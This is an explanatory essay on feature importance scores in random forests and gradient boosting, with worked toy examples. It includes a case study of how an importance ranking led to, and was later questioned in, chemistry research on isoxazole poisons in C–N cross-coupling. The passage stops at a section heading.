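# Feature importance in tree ensembles: telling a learned mechanism from a shortcut

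## How tree ensembles learn and how their features are scored

Feature importance scores rank the inputs of a predictive model by how much the model, or its accuracy, depends on them. Researchers compute these scores most often for tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The two common kinds of tree ensemble are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Physicists used boosted trees in the analysis that led to the detection of the Higgs boson (Louppe, 2014), and biologists use random forests to look for biomarkers. In *Understanding Random Forests*, Louppe also notes that practitioners often care as much about understanding a phenomenon as predicting it. A feature ranking seems to offer that understanding, and computing one takes a single extra line of code.

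Suppose a team of ecologists measures several hundred lakes and trains a random forest to predict which ones will have an algal bloom. The forest is right for nine in ten of the lakes it wasn't trained on. One feature, which we call the dominant feature, scores far higher than all the others, and the team writes in its abstract that the model has found the mechanism behind blooms. Whether that claim is justified depends on which score they computed, which lakes they tested on, and what they mean by "mechanism".

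### How one tree chooses its splits

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features. Each question sits at a node and splits the cases there into two groups. Here are eight lakes, with invented numbers:

| Lake | Phosphorus (µg/L) | Bathers per day | Bloom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | no |
| B | 12 | 41 | no |
| C | 18 | 22 | no |
| D | 26 | 30 | yes |
| E | 31 | 15 | yes |
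| F | 35 | 4 | no |
| G | 44 | 70 | yes |
| H | 60 | 55 | yes |

The training algorithm starts with all eight lakes in one group and looks for the single question that best separates the blooms from the rest. "Best" needs a measure, and a common one is Gini impurity. If a fraction p of the lakes at a node bloomed, then

impurity = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

This is zero when all the lakes at the node had the same outcome, and it peaks at 0.5 for an even mix. (When the outcome is a number, such as the mass of algae, the variance usually takes the place of Gini impurity.) For every feature and every possible cut-off, the algorithm computes

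decrease = impurity(parent) − (share of cases going left) × impurity(left) − (share going right) × impurity(right)

and keeps the split with the largest decrease.

With four blooms in eight lakes, the impurity starts at 0.5. Cutting phosphorus at 22 puts lakes A, B and C in the left group, which has no blooms and an impurity of zero. The right group has four blooms in five lakes, so its impurity is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. The decrease is 0.5 − (5/8 × 0.32) = 0.30. No cut on bathers decreases impurity by more than 0.17, so the tree splits on phosphorus.

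The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group. Of the five phosphorus-rich lakes, only Lake F had no bloom, and it had four bathers. A cut at 9.5 bathers separates it from the other four and removes all the remaining impurity, whereas a further cut on phosphorus would remove very little. So the finished tree predicts a bloom where phosphorus exceeds 22 and at least ten people swim.

An ecologist would guess that Lake F is cold, which would explain both why people don't want to swim there and why algae grow slowly. The algorithm has no access to that explanation. It added bather counts to the tree because splitting on them reduced the error measure it minimizes.

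### Random forests and gradient boosting

A tree that keeps splitting until every group is pure will usually fit noise in its training data. Ensembles reduce this overfitting in two ways.

A random forest grows many trees independently and averages their predictions. For each tree, the algorithm draws a bootstrap sample of n cases at random, with replacement, from the n available, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. At each node, it chooses the split from a random subset of the features. The trees therefore make different mistakes, many of which cancel in the average.

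Gradient boosting grows its trees in sequence. It starts from a constant prediction, works out how far off that prediction is for each case, and fits a small tree to the errors. It then adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction and starts again on whatever error remains:

new prediction = old prediction + η × output of the new tree

The learning rate η is small, so each tree changes the predictions only slightly. By default, LightGBM, a popular boosting library, fits 100 trees with η = 0.1 and at most 31 final groups (leaves) per tree. Its default minimum of 20 cases per leaf would prevent it from splitting the eight lakes at all.

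### Training data, test data and out-of-bag cases

The algorithm chooses its splits using the training data. The researcher holds back other cases, called test data, and uses them only to measure accuracy, because a model that performs well on its training data may simply have memorized it.

Random forests have a built-in substitute for a separate test set. Each tree is trained on a bootstrap sample, which misses any given case with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% for large n. The missing cases are "out of bag" for that tree. The researcher can test the forest on a lake by using only the trees whose samples left it out.

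The usual way to make a test set is to split the cases at random, for example training on 80% and testing on the other 20%. This measures how well the model does on more lakes of the same kind, sampled by the same people in the same way. If the data contain a quirk of that sampling, it is in both parts, so learning it raises the model's test score.

### Five ways to score a feature

The simplest score, node-count importance, is how many nodes across all the trees split on the feature. In the lake tree, phosphorus and bathers tie with one node each.

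Impurity importance adds up what those splits achieved. For a feature j,

impurity importance of j = sum, over the nodes that split on j, of (share of all training cases at the node) × (decrease at the node)

and a forest averages this over its trees. Phosphorus scores 0.30. The bather split happens at a node holding five of the eight lakes and removes an impurity of 0.32, so bathers score 5/8 × 0.32 = 0.20. Together they account for the whole of the initial 0.5, and software that rescales the scores to sum to one would print 0.6 and 0.4.

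Boosting libraries keep the same accounts but record the fall in the loss (the measure of error that training minimizes), and they call it gain. XGBoost, another widely used library, computes the gain of a split as

gain = G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ)

where G and H are sums of the first and second derivatives of the loss over the cases on the left and right, and λ is a penalty that discourages extreme predictions. Node counts and impurity importance both come free with training. Both therefore describe the training data, and each has biases of its own.

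Permutation importance starts from a finished model. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, an R package for computing importance scores, define it as a difference between two expected losses:

permutation importance of j = E[loss with feature j shuffled] − E[loss with the original data]

To measure a feature's importance, researchers can shuffle its values among the cases, run the unchanged model again, and record how much worse it performs. Because the result depends on the shuffle, they average over several shuffles.

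The lake tree is small enough that we can average the loss in accuracy over every possible shuffle. Two of the eight bather counts are below the cut at 9.5. Each of the four blooming lakes therefore has a one-in-four chance of receiving a low count and being misclassified, and Lake F has a three-in-four chance of receiving a high count and being misclassified. That makes 4 × 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.75 expected errors in eight lakes, a loss in accuracy of 0.22. The same calculation for phosphorus gives a loss of 0.34.

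Refit importance also compares two losses, but the researcher trains a second model. Delete the feature (or replace it with noise), train again from scratch, and compare:

refit importance of j = E[loss of the model trained without j] − E[loss of the full model]

Burk and colleagues call the version that deletes the column "leave-one-covariate-out." It requires one extra training run per feature, or more if training involves chance.

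On the eight training lakes, the refit importance of bathers is zero, because a tree using only phosphorus can isolate Lake F with cuts at 33 and 39.5 and still classify every lake correctly. The refit importance of phosphorus is also zero, since a tree using only bather counts can classify all eight lakes correctly too. A safe band of phosphorus between 33 and 39.5 is not credible, but only new lakes would expose the error, so accuracy-based scores should be computed on test or out-of-bag cases.

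SHAP values split up a single prediction. They come from a rule in game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. For one lake, let v(S) be the model's average prediction when the features in the set S keep that lake's values and the remaining features vary as they do in the data. With p features in all,

SHAP value of j = sum, over all sets S without j, of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

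where |S| is the number of features in S. The factorials just average over every order in which one could reveal the features.

Take Lake F and write 1 for a predicted bloom. With nothing revealed, the average prediction is 0.5. Revealing the phosphorus level alone raises it to 0.75, because six of the eight bather counts would then lead to a bloom. Revealing the bather count alone drops it to 0, and it stays at 0 with both revealed. Averaged over the two orders:

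- phosphorus: ½ × (0.75 − 0.5) + ½ × (0 − 0) = +0.125
- bathers: ½ × (0 − 0.5) + ½ × (0 − 0.75) = −0.625

The two contributions add up to −0.5, which is the prediction for Lake F minus the average prediction. For this lake, the contribution from bathers is five times the size of the one from phosphorus, even though phosphorus has the higher impurity and permutation importance for the tree as a whole.

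People usually rank features with SHAP by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over many cases. Burk and colleagues note that this average is on the scale of predictions, while permutation and refit importance are on the scale of loss. A feature that changes predictions without making them more accurate can therefore rank high. A related method, SAGE, applies the same Shapley weights to the model's performance instead.

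### What the software calls these scores

The names in the packages are a mess, and a paper that reports "XGBoost feature importance" has not yet told its readers which quantity it means. XGBoost's *Python API Reference* defines five options for trees:

- "weight" is the number of splits that use the feature, so it is node-count importance.
- "gain" is the average gain per split.
- "total_gain" is the sum of those gains, the boosted counterpart of impurity importance.
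- "cover" is the average coverage of the feature's splits, roughly how many training cases pass through them.
- "total_cover" is the corresponding sum.

In R, XGBoost uses "Gain" differently, to mean each feature's share of the total gain. "Frequency" is the node count as a percentage. Both definitions are from XGBoost's *Feature importance* page. In LightGBM, "gain" means a feature's total gain.

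Total gain and average gain can rank the same features in opposite orders. Suppose feature A splits one node with a gain of 50, and feature B splits 40 nodes with a gain of 5 each. A ranks first by average gain (50 to 5), but B ranks first by total gain (200 to 50) and by number of splits (40 to 1).

Defaults differ as well, sometimes within one package:

| Package and function | Default score | What it measures |
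|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (Python), `get_score` | weight | node count |
| XGBoost (Python), `plot_importance` | weight | node count |
| XGBoost (Python), `feature_importances_` | gain | average gain per split |
| XGBoost (R), importance plot | Gain | share of total gain |
| LightGBM (Python), `feature_importances_` | split | node count |
| CatBoost, most tasks | PredictionValuesChange | average change in the prediction |
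| CatBoost, ranking tasks | LossFunctionChange | approximate refit importance |
| scikit-learn random forest, `feature_importances_` | (only one) | impurity importance, rescaled to sum to one |

In XGBoost, `feature_importances_` defaults to gain, according to MLJAR's *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python* and the source code of an earlier release. The plotting function defaults to weight in the copy of its code that Medial EarlySign's *Medial Code Documentation* reproduces. A researcher who prints the scores and then plots them may therefore get two different rankings from one model. The plot labels its axis "F score", which is unrelated to the F-score used to evaluate classifiers.

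CatBoost, a third boosting library, scores features differently. According to its *Feature importance* page, PredictionValuesChange measures how much the prediction changes on average between leaves on either side of a feature's splits, scaled so that the scores for all features sum to 100. LossFunctionChange estimates what the loss would be without the feature. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so the library removes the feature from the existing trees instead.

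### Mechanism, proxy, confounder and shortcut

Phosphorus feeds algae, so blooms become rarer if a town cuts the phosphorus running into its lake. This relationship is a mechanism because it persists when someone deliberately changes the feature itself.

Bather counts predict blooms for a different reason. Warm weather brings out swimmers and also makes algae grow faster. The warmth is a confounder, a common cause of the feature and the outcome. The bather count is a proxy, a feature that predicts the outcome because it is associated with the real cause, so banning swimming would not affect the algae.

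Suppose the data also include a column for the laboratory that analyzed each water sample, and the environment agency sends samples to Laboratory 2 whenever residents have complained of green water. "Laboratory 2" will then predict blooms very well, but only until the agency starts assigning laboratories at random. The column is a shortcut because it works in the collected data but fails when the conditions that produced the pattern change. Randomly splitting the lakes into training and test sets will not reveal the shortcut, since complaints decided the laboratory in both sets.

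The categories overlap. The bather count works as a proxy as long as people swim when it is warm. If the council closes the beaches one summer, the count becomes a shortcut that no longer works.

### Three claims that people rest on a ranking

When a paper puts a feature at the top of a ranking, it may be claiming any of three things. With bathers as the feature, they are:

1. The model uses the bather count.
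2. The bather count helps predict blooms.
3. Changing the number of bathers changes whether a lake blooms.

The model uses bather counts, and anyone can check this by inspecting its trees or shuffling the column. Burk and colleagues call this kind of reliance, which is a property of one fitted model, "model importance".

A single model cannot settle whether bather counts help predict blooms in lakes generally, because another forest trained on a different sample might rely on air temperature and predict blooms just as well. Burk and colleagues distinguish two kinds of importance. "Learner importance" is how much models of a given type rely on a feature when they are retrained on fresh samples. Their package issues a warning if a user tries to draw statistical conclusions from fewer than ten rounds of resampling. The second kind is the feature's importance to the best possible predictor. Nobody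 has that predictor, so researchers approximate it with the strongest model they can build.

The claim about changing the number of bathers is causal, and it is what the ecologists mean when they write "mechanism". Burk and colleagues state that feature importance does not imply a causal effect. In the lake example, the tree uses bather counts, and the counts carry information about blooms because they stand in for warmth, which nobody measured. The causal claim is still false. For phosphorus, all three claims are true. The scores don't show this difference. They are 0.30 and 0.20 on impurity, and 0.34 and 0.22 on permutation, so the two features appear to differ only in strength. Finding out which one feeds the algae requires an experiment or causal assumptions from outside the table.

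## The case for reading a ranking as a clue to mechanism

The lake ecologists could settle their question by removing the phosphorus from some lakes, closing the beaches at others, and waiting a few summers. That is practical for two features but not for 120, so somebody has to decide which experiment to run first. Defenders of feature rankings usually have this decision in mind. They only need the top feature to be a cause, or lead to one, more often than a feature chosen at random would.

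A ranking can be a useful clue to mechanism even if most of its top features are irrelevant. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that five of 120 features are involved in the mechanism. An experiment on a randomly chosen feature then has a 1-in-24 chance of testing a relevant one. If two of the five are in the ranking's top ten, an experiment on a feature chosen from those ten has a one-in-five chance. Most of the experiments would still test irrelevant features, but finding a relevant one would take about a fifth as many experiments on average.

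There is decent reason to expect a ranking to offer useful clues to mechanism, because real causes that vary from case to case usually leave a trace in the data, as phosphorus did in the lakes. Proxies and shortcuts also predict well, so they rank near the top too, but a reasonable score places most irrelevant features lower. A proxy can also help identify a cause. For example, an ecologist who asks why bather counts rank high will quickly think of warm weather.

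Somebody has to follow up a ranking to find out whether it was a good lead. One group of chemists published a ranking, ran experiments on the hypothesis they drew from it, answered their critics in print, and three years later put their own model through a harsher test.

### From 120 descriptors to one side reaction

The group studied the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, which joins a carbon ring to a nitrogen atom and is valuable to drug makers. The ring starts with a halogen (chlorine, bromine or iodine) attached. A palladium catalyst inserts into the bond between the ring and the halogen, a step called oxidative addition, and the nitrogen then replaces the halogen. The yield is the amount of product as a percentage of the theoretical maximum.

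C–N cross-coupling tends to give poor yields when the molecules contain an isoxazole, a five-membered ring with adjacent nitrogen and oxygen atoms. Isoxazoles have drug-like properties but appear in few successful drugs. In *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning*, Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018) tried to predict which isoxazoles would spoil the reaction. They put each one in as a separate additive instead of building it into the starting materials, so they could test 345 pairings of additive and halide without first making and purifying every possible product.

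A robot ran every combination of 15 halides, 4 ligands (molecules that bind to the palladium and tune it), 3 bases and 23 additives. With controls, that made 4,608 reactions on three plates of 1,536 wells each. About 30% gave no product.

Chemists who model reactions normally pick a few descriptors by hand, using a hypothesis about the mechanism to decide which ones should matter. To avoid this, the team wrote software that ran quantum-chemical calculations on every ingredient and extracted 120 numbers per reaction, including atomic charges, orbital energies and vibration frequencies, without selecting them by hypothesis. A ranking of hand-picked descriptors can only return some version of the hypothesis used to pick them, so leaving the descriptors unselected meant the ranking could reveal something the chemists had not expected.

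The team trained several kinds of model on a random 70% of the data and tested them on the other 30%. Linear regression did badly. The random forest did best, with a root mean square error of 7.8 percentage points of yield and an R² (the share of the variation in yields that the predictions account for) of 0.92. A forest trained on only 5% of the data still beat linear regression trained on 70%. In a harder test, the team trained on 15 additives and predicted yields for the other eight. The error rose to 11.3 points and R² fell to 0.83.

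Next they ranked the descriptors. The paper describes shuffling a descriptor's values and retraining the model, which would make the score a kind of refit importance. But the team's released code calls the standard function in R's random forest package, which shuffles without retraining, so the published ranking is probably permutation importance.

Four of the top five descriptors belonged to the additive:

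- the NMR shift of the carbon called C3, which sits next to the nitrogen in the isoxazole ring
- the energy of the lowest empty orbital (LUMO), which indicates how readily the molecule accepts electrons
- the electric charge on the ring's oxygen
- the electric charge on another ring carbon, C5

The fifth was an NMR shift on the halide. An NMR shift, given in parts per million (ppm), depends on how well the surrounding electrons shield an atom's nucleus from a magnetic field. The software calculated these shifts without experimental measurements.

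A chemist would notice that those four additive descriptors all bear on how readily the isoxazole accepts electrons. Palladium in the right state donates electrons when it inserts itself into a bond, so the team guessed that some of the palladium was inserting itself into the additive's nitrogen–oxygen bond instead of reacting with the halide. Other metals were known to do this to isoxazoles, but palladium wasn't. The guess required knowledge of chemistry, because the names of the four descriptors contain no reference to palladium or nitrogen–oxygen bonds.

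To test it, the team took the two isoxazoles with the smallest and largest predicted C3 shifts in their test set and mixed each with a palladium complex in benzene at room temperature. The small-shift isoxazole did not react. The large-shift one formed a new substance within an hour, and NMR and mass spectrometry gave strong evidence that palladium had inserted itself into the nitrogen–oxygen bond. The team then made each isoxazole compete with a halide for the palladium. The palladium reacted only with the halide in the small-shift mixture, but with both compounds in roughly equal amounts in the large-shift mixture.

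This is about the best result the approach can be expected to produce. A list of 120 numbers led to a reaction that chemists had not reported for palladium, and an experiment showed that it can happen. But the experiment used only two isoxazoles and a different palladium complex from those in the screen, and it did not show how much of the lost yield the side reaction explains.

Ahneman and colleagues called the results consistent with their hypothesis, but warned that "one should be hesitant to perform direct causal inference" and conceded that a chemist could have reached the same idea by other means. They claimed that the ranking can generate hypotheses, especially for datasets with too many dimensions for anyone to spot a pattern by eye.

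### Random labels predicted almost as well

Within months, Chuang and Keiser (2018) objected in *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”*. They trained the same algorithm on the same reactions but replaced each ingredient's chemical descriptors with random numbers. Each ingredient kept the same numbers throughout, so the numbers identified it but carried no information about its chemistry. The pair also tried "one-hot" labels, a set of columns that mark each ingredient as present or absent.

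On the random 70/30 split, models trained on either kind of label predicted yields almost exactly as well as the model trained on the 120 descriptors. The overall scores were also similar on the eight held-out additives. Chuang and Keiser concluded that the study's design could not distinguish a model that uses chemistry from one that doesn't.

The C3 shift differs from one additive to the next, so a forest can use it to identify the additive. If one additive gives poor yields, the forest can learn to predict poor yields for reactions with a shift near that additive's value. A descriptor used this way would score high on importance even if NMR shifts had nothing to do with yields.

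The objection doesn't undermine the laboratory results, which showed that palladium reacted with the large-shift isoxazole. But if the forest was only identifying compounds, the ranking deserves little credit for the discovery, and another team that follows such a ranking shouldn't expect to be as lucky.

### How the choice of test set drives the answer

Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues (2018) conceded in *Response to Comment on “Predicting reaction performance”* that a test on a random split can show only that random forests beat other algorithms. Each additive appears in up to 180 reactions (15 halides × 4 ligands × 3 bases). A random 70% of the data contains about 126 of them, so the forest can learn how each additive behaves whatever label identifies it.

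In another control, they scrambled the yields and retrained the model. R² dropped to −0.01, so the original model had found some real structure. This control doesn't help much here, because a model trained on labels should also fail with scrambled yields.

Their main argument was about additives the model has never seen. Labels carry no information about these, so a label model has to treat them all alike. Suppose one mixture of halide, ligand and base averages a 20% yield over the known additives, and another averages 60%. The label model will predict roughly 20% and 60% whatever the new additive is. If the additive is harmless, both predictions will be about right. If it is a poison that cuts both yields to 5%, the predictions will be 15 and 55 points too high.

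So a test made up of ordinary additives can't separate the two models, and the original test was close to that, since six of its eight additives gave average yields. Estrada and colleagues admitted that it was a poor choice for the purpose. When they looked at the additives one by one, they found a difference that didn't show in the overall score. For one mild poison, the model with chemical descriptors had an R² of 0.90 and the label model had 0.31.

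The dataset has four severe poisons, all on the second of the three plates. This explains another of Chuang and Keiser's results. When they trained on the first and third plates and tested on the second, even the model with chemical descriptors had an R² of only 0.19. Its training data contained no severe poisons, so it could hardly have learned to recognize them. When Estrada and colleagues swapped one of the four into the training data, the descriptor model's R² rose to 0.64, while the label model's stayed at 0.19.

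They then built 14 test sets on the same pattern, moving one, two or three of the four poisons into the training data in every possible way. The average R² was 0.63 with chemical descriptors and 0.36 with labels. They also tried a more neutral design called activity ranking. They sorted the additives by average yield, kept the best and the worst for training, and assigned the remaining 20 in turn to four test sets. With this design, the scores were 0.69 with descriptors and 0.61 with labels, though the figure for labels appears only in an endnote.

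| Additives in the test set | R², chemical descriptors | R², reagent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, mostly ordinary additives | 0.81 | similar |
| First plate, with one poison swapped in | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Second plate, with one poison swapped out | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 14 constructed sets, one to three poisons each | 0.63 ± 0.12 | 0.36 ± 0.20 |
| Activity ranking, four sets | 0.69 ± 0.12 | 0.61 ± 0.11 |

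(The reply gives 0.81 for the test that the original paper put at 0.83.)

The models and the chemistry are the same in every row, and only the number of unusual additives in the test set changes. Under activity ranking, the worst poison is always in the training data, and dealing out the remaining additives in order puts the other three severe poisons in three different test sets. Each test set therefore has at most one severe poison among its five additives, and labels do nearly as well as chemistry. Labels do badly on the 14 constructed sets, which have up to three poisons each.

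Both designs are valid, because they answer different questions. A chemist who wants to know whether a new additive will wreck a reaction should focus on the poisons. The activity ranking is more useful for judging how good the model is on a typical new additive, and there the gap of 0.08 is smaller than the spread between test sets. The poisons are arguably also the right additives to study for the mechanism, since they do something that needs explaining.

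I would still discount the 14 sets somewhat.

The team designed the 14 trials after seeing the criticism, and all of them reuse the same four poisons, so they are far from independent. The reported significance (P < 0.01) therefore deserves less weight.

Labels are also a weak baseline for new additives, because they can make predictions worse. A new additive's random numbers may happen to resemble those of a known poison, and the forest will then predict a failed reaction for no chemical reason. A model that ignores the additive is a fairer baseline. Estrada and colleagues trained one, and its R² averaged 0.54 over the 14 sets. Compared with that model, the additive's chemistry adds about 0.09 to R², a third of the gap between 0.63 and 0.36.

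The reply also checked the ranking itself. Chuang and Keiser had shown that random forests can favor some descriptors for reasons unrelated to chemistry, so the team reran the analysis with a variant of the algorithm that avoids this bias. The C3 shifts of the additive and the halide both stayed in the top five. The team conceded that with only three bases and four ligands, they could hardly tell whether the forest was using a base or ligand descriptor as chemical information or just as a label for the molecule.

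Olexandr Isayev, a chemist who was not part of either team, told Chemistry World that the truth was probably somewhere in between.

### Leaving out one additive at a time

Three years later, the same laboratory returned to the question with a stricter test in *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning* (Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues, 2021), and credited the exchange with Chuang and Keiser for the change. They removed one additive and all of its reactions, trained on the other 21 additives, predicted the removed reactions, and repeated this for all 22 additives in the modeled data. Because they tested every additive, the result did not depend on a choice of test additives that others could dispute.

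They compared seven algorithms with two baselines. One baseline was a random forest with random numbers in place of descriptors. The other used no machine learning. It predicted the yield of a reaction with a new additive by averaging the yields of reactions with the same halide, ligand and base over all the known additives.

The random forest with chemical descriptors was the only model that significantly beat both. Its advantage over random numbers was 2 to 6% (95% confidence interval), and Żurański and colleagues said that a gain of this size doesn't make the model more useful for prediction. The error also ranged from 5 points of yield for some additives to 25 for others.

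A second dataset covered 740 reactions that replace an alcohol group with fluorine. When the team left out one of its 37 alcohols at a time, all nine models performed about equally well, so there was no gain over the simple average. This is probably because alcohols vary much more than isoxazoles, which makes 37 of them a sparse sample. A feature ranking from a model trained on this dataset would have looked as good as any other, but there would have been no reason to believe it reflected chemistry that carries over to new alcohols.

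Chemists still use the Buchwald–Hartwig data as a benchmark, and they have partly learned the lesson about test sets. *Uni-Mol3* (2025), which presents a large pretrained model of chemical reactions, reports its yield predictions on four test sets made of unseen additives. Ismail, Landrum and Riniker (2026), in *Yield Smarter, Not Harder*, returned to random splits of the same data and found that one-hot labels gave the highest errors of five kinds of input but still did surprisingly well. They want studies of this kind to be required to compare their models with baselines that need little compute.

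A gain of 2 to 6% is useful for interpretation, even though it may be too small to help with prediction. The two forests differ only in their inputs, real descriptors in one and random numbers in the other, so the gain must come from the chemistry in the descriptors. To find which descriptors produced it, Żurański and colleagues replaced the descriptors of one type of ingredient at a time with random numbers, retrained, and repeated the test.

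Only the additive's descriptors mattered, since replacing those of the halides, ligands or bases caused no significant loss. This changes how one should read the 2018 ranking, which had the halide's C3 shift in the top five. The halide does affect the yield, but every halide was in the training data, so the descriptors only had to distinguish the halides, and random numbers did that just as well. The bias-resistant algorithm also kept the shift in the top five, because it corrects for how forests choose among descriptors, and a descriptor that identifies the halide does improve predictions.

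Out-of-bag testing doesn't detect this either. As Żurański and colleagues point out, a bootstrap sample draws individual reactions, so nearly every tree trains on every molecule. A reaction can be out of bag for a tree that has trained on a hundred other reactions with the same additive. The package computes its built-in importance score on out-of-bag cases, so the score includes all the accuracy a descriptor adds by identifying molecules already in the tree's training data.

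### What the C3 shift stood for

When the team replaced the additive's descriptors one at a time, most of the losses in performance were too small to be significant. The descriptors are correlated, so the forest can use the others when one is missing. Descriptors of the C3 carbon ranked highest, with the C3 NMR shift first, as in 2018.

This time the team also drew a partial dependence plot for the shift, which shows how the model's average prediction changes as that one feature varies. If yields depended on how readily the isoxazole accepts electrons, one would expect a gradual slope. The plot looked more like a step, with lower predicted yields for additives with a shift below 150 ppm and a jump for those above it.

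A yes-or-no property would produce a step, so the team looked at the structures on either side. Most of the additives with a C3 shift below 150 ppm have a hydrogen atom attached to C3, while those above it have some other group there. The reaction poisons tended to have the hydrogen. The data table had no column for this bond, only 120 calculated numbers, and the C3 shift happened to separate the additives with the hydrogen from those without it.

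That gave the chemists a more specific idea. Once palladium has inserted into the nitrogen–oxygen bond, a base could pull the hydrogen off C3, and the ring would then open and rearrange into a different molecule. An isoxazole with no hydrogen at C3 can't do this. The evidence so far is suggestive. Isoxazoles did not rearrange without palladium, even when heated. The team had identified a compound of palladium and one isoxazole that may be the intermediate. When they added the molecule that one of the severe poisons should turn into, it severely inhibited the coupling. They could not tell whether the palladium compound, the rearranged molecule, or both cause the inhibition.

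The 2018 experiment and the 2021 plot seem to conflict. In the experiment, the isoxazole with the largest C3 shift reacted with palladium, and the one with the smallest shift did not. If that pattern were general, choosing additives with small shifts would protect the yield, but in the 2021 plot those additives have the lower yields and include most of the poisons. The two results could both hold if the reaction can tolerate the palladium's attack on the ring and the later rearrangement does most of the harm, but the experiments don't establish this.

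The C3 shift was informative both times, but it is still a proxy. Chemists can't change an NMR shift without changing the molecule, and different changes would separate the two explanations. If the bond is what matters, replacing the hydrogen on C3 with a carbon group should restore the yield, but raising the shift by altering the far side of the ring, with the hydrogen still in place, should not. The forest can't tell these changes apart because both appear as a higher number in the same column.

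There is also less evidence for this step than there appears to be. The dataset has 3,955 reactions, but the C3 shift takes at most 22 values, one per additive, and only four additives are severe poisons. Many other properties could divide 22 molecules similarly. Żurański and colleagues add that their forest fitted its training data much more closely than it predicted new additives, which makes its internal patterns weak evidence of mechanism. They also acknowledge that chemists might have noticed the C3 hydrogen without a model.

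A defender of rankings can accept all of this. The top-ranked descriptor pointed to the right part of the right molecule, and two rounds of experiments found real chemistry there. The accompanying explanation changed between the rounds, which would be a serious problem if it had been presented as a discovery but is normal for a hypothesis.

### A nickel reaction in 2025

The laboratory has kept using the approach. In *Applying Active Learning toward Building a Generalizable Model*, Souza, Ricke and colleagues (2025) modeled a newer reaction in which a nickel catalyst, helped by light, joins two carbon fragments, an aryl bromide (bromine on an aromatic ring) and an alkyl bromide (bromine on a non-aromatic carbon).

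There were tens of thousands of possible pairs, so the team used the forest to help choose the experiments. In each round they tested the alkyl bromides for which predictions varied most across the individual trees, then retrained the forest. They also tested the method on four aryl bromides that were not yet in the training data. For these, they picked some alkyl bromides for which the forest predicted success and a second model, trained on randomly chosen experiments, predicted failure, and others for which the predictions were reversed. Of the reactions that only the forest predicted would work, 80% gave a yield above 10%, compared with 36% of those that only the second model predicted would work.

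They then ranked the calculated features by permutation importance. The top three all described the alkyl bromide. The leading features included the energy needed to remove its bromine atom and the LUMO energy of the radical (a molecule with an unpaired electron) left behind. Chemists already thought that the reaction removes the bromine atom and that nickel then captures the radical, and Souza and colleagues describe the ranking as consistent with that mechanism.

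Consistency is weaker support here than it would have been in 2018. The team chose the calculated features for their relevance to the radicals in the proposed mechanism, so it is not very surprising that radical-related features rank at the top. The dataset is also weighted toward alkyl bromides, with about 60 of them and only 12 aryl bromides, and the team connects the ranking to this imbalance in the paper. The top two features also sort the alkyl bromides into familiar families, such as those with the bromine next to a double bond or a carbonyl group, so they may be standing in for a category, as the C3 shift may be.

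Souza and colleagues also trained a separate forest for each of the 12 aryl bromides and compared the feature rankings. The ranking for one crowded, electron-rich aryl bromide differed from the rest, and this molecule coupled best with alkyl bromides whose radicals had high LUMO energies. They suggest that the step in which nickel captures the radical may be the bottleneck for this molecule. Each forest trained on only about 32 alkyl bromides, so the difference could be noise, but the suggestion is specific enough for a chemist to test.

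## Why counting nodes misleads

The chemists ranked their descriptors by how much accuracy fell when they scrambled each one. Many researchers instead report their software's default score, which in LightGBM is the node count, the number of splits that use a feature. The library's plotting function labels the axis "Feature importance", so a reader can't tell that the bars show node counts.

A node count can rank a column of random numbers far above a feature that predicts the outcome nine times in ten, even though the algorithm picks the split that reduces the error most at every node. A data set with only two features shows why.

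### A useful feature and a column of noise

In an invented dataset of 1,000 cases, half have outcome 1 and half have outcome 0. One feature, b, is also split evenly between 0 and 1, and it matches the outcome in 90% of cases. The other feature, u, is a random number with many decimal places, drawn separately for each case and unrelated to the outcome.

A fully grown tree, which keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, splits on b first. That split produces two halves of 500 cases, each with 450 cases of one outcome and 50 of the other. This lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18, a decrease of 0.32. No cut on u lowers it nearly as much.

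The tree can't use b again, because every case within a half has the same value of b. A binary feature can appear only once on any path from the top of a tree to a leaf. To separate the 50 exceptions in each half from the other 450 cases, the tree has to cut on u.

We can estimate how many cuts that takes by sorting the 500 cases of one half by u. Since u is noise, the 50 exceptions fall at random positions. There are 499 pairs of neighbors, and the two cases in a pair have different outcomes with probability 2 × (450/500) × (50/499), or about 0.18. The outcome therefore changes about 499 × 0.18 = 90 times. The tree needs one cut for each change, so it makes about 90 cuts in this half and 90 in the other.

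The finished tree splits once on b and about 180 times on u, a column of random numbers, so b gets 0.6% of the node count. Treating node count as importance would therefore make u the dominant feature.

The other scores all put b first:

| Score | b | u |
|---|---|---|
| Node count | 1 (0.6%) | about 180 (99.4%) |
| Impurity importance | 0.32 (64%) | 0.18 (36%) |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.40 (75%) | 0.14 (25%) |
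| Permutation importance, fresh cases | 0.32 | 0 |
| Refit importance, fresh cases | 0.32 | −0.08 |

A fully grown tree removes all the impurity, 0.50 in total. The single split on b removes 0.32, and the 180 splits on u together remove the other 0.18, about 0.001 each.

Permutation importance is measured from the tree's accuracy on fresh cases. The tree's prediction follows b unless the new case's value of u lands in one of the narrow intervals around the training exceptions, which happens about 10% of the time. The prediction is right if it follows b and b is right (0.9 × 0.9), or if it contradicts b and b is wrong (0.1 × 0.1), so the accuracy is 0.82. Shuffling b reduces it to 0.50, which is chance level. Shuffling u leaves it at 0.82, because the shuffled values are as random as the original ones.

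Deleting u and retraining improves the model. A tree that has only b is right 90% of the time, so the 180 splits on u cost 8 points of accuracy. (The feature b could still be a shortcut, but it does predict the outcome.)

The feature u receives a quarter of the total SHAP importance because the tree uses it to decide some predictions, even though doing so makes them less accurate. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) addresses the same weakness, which is that SHAP assigns importance to uninformative features with many distinct values.

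### What makes a node count rise

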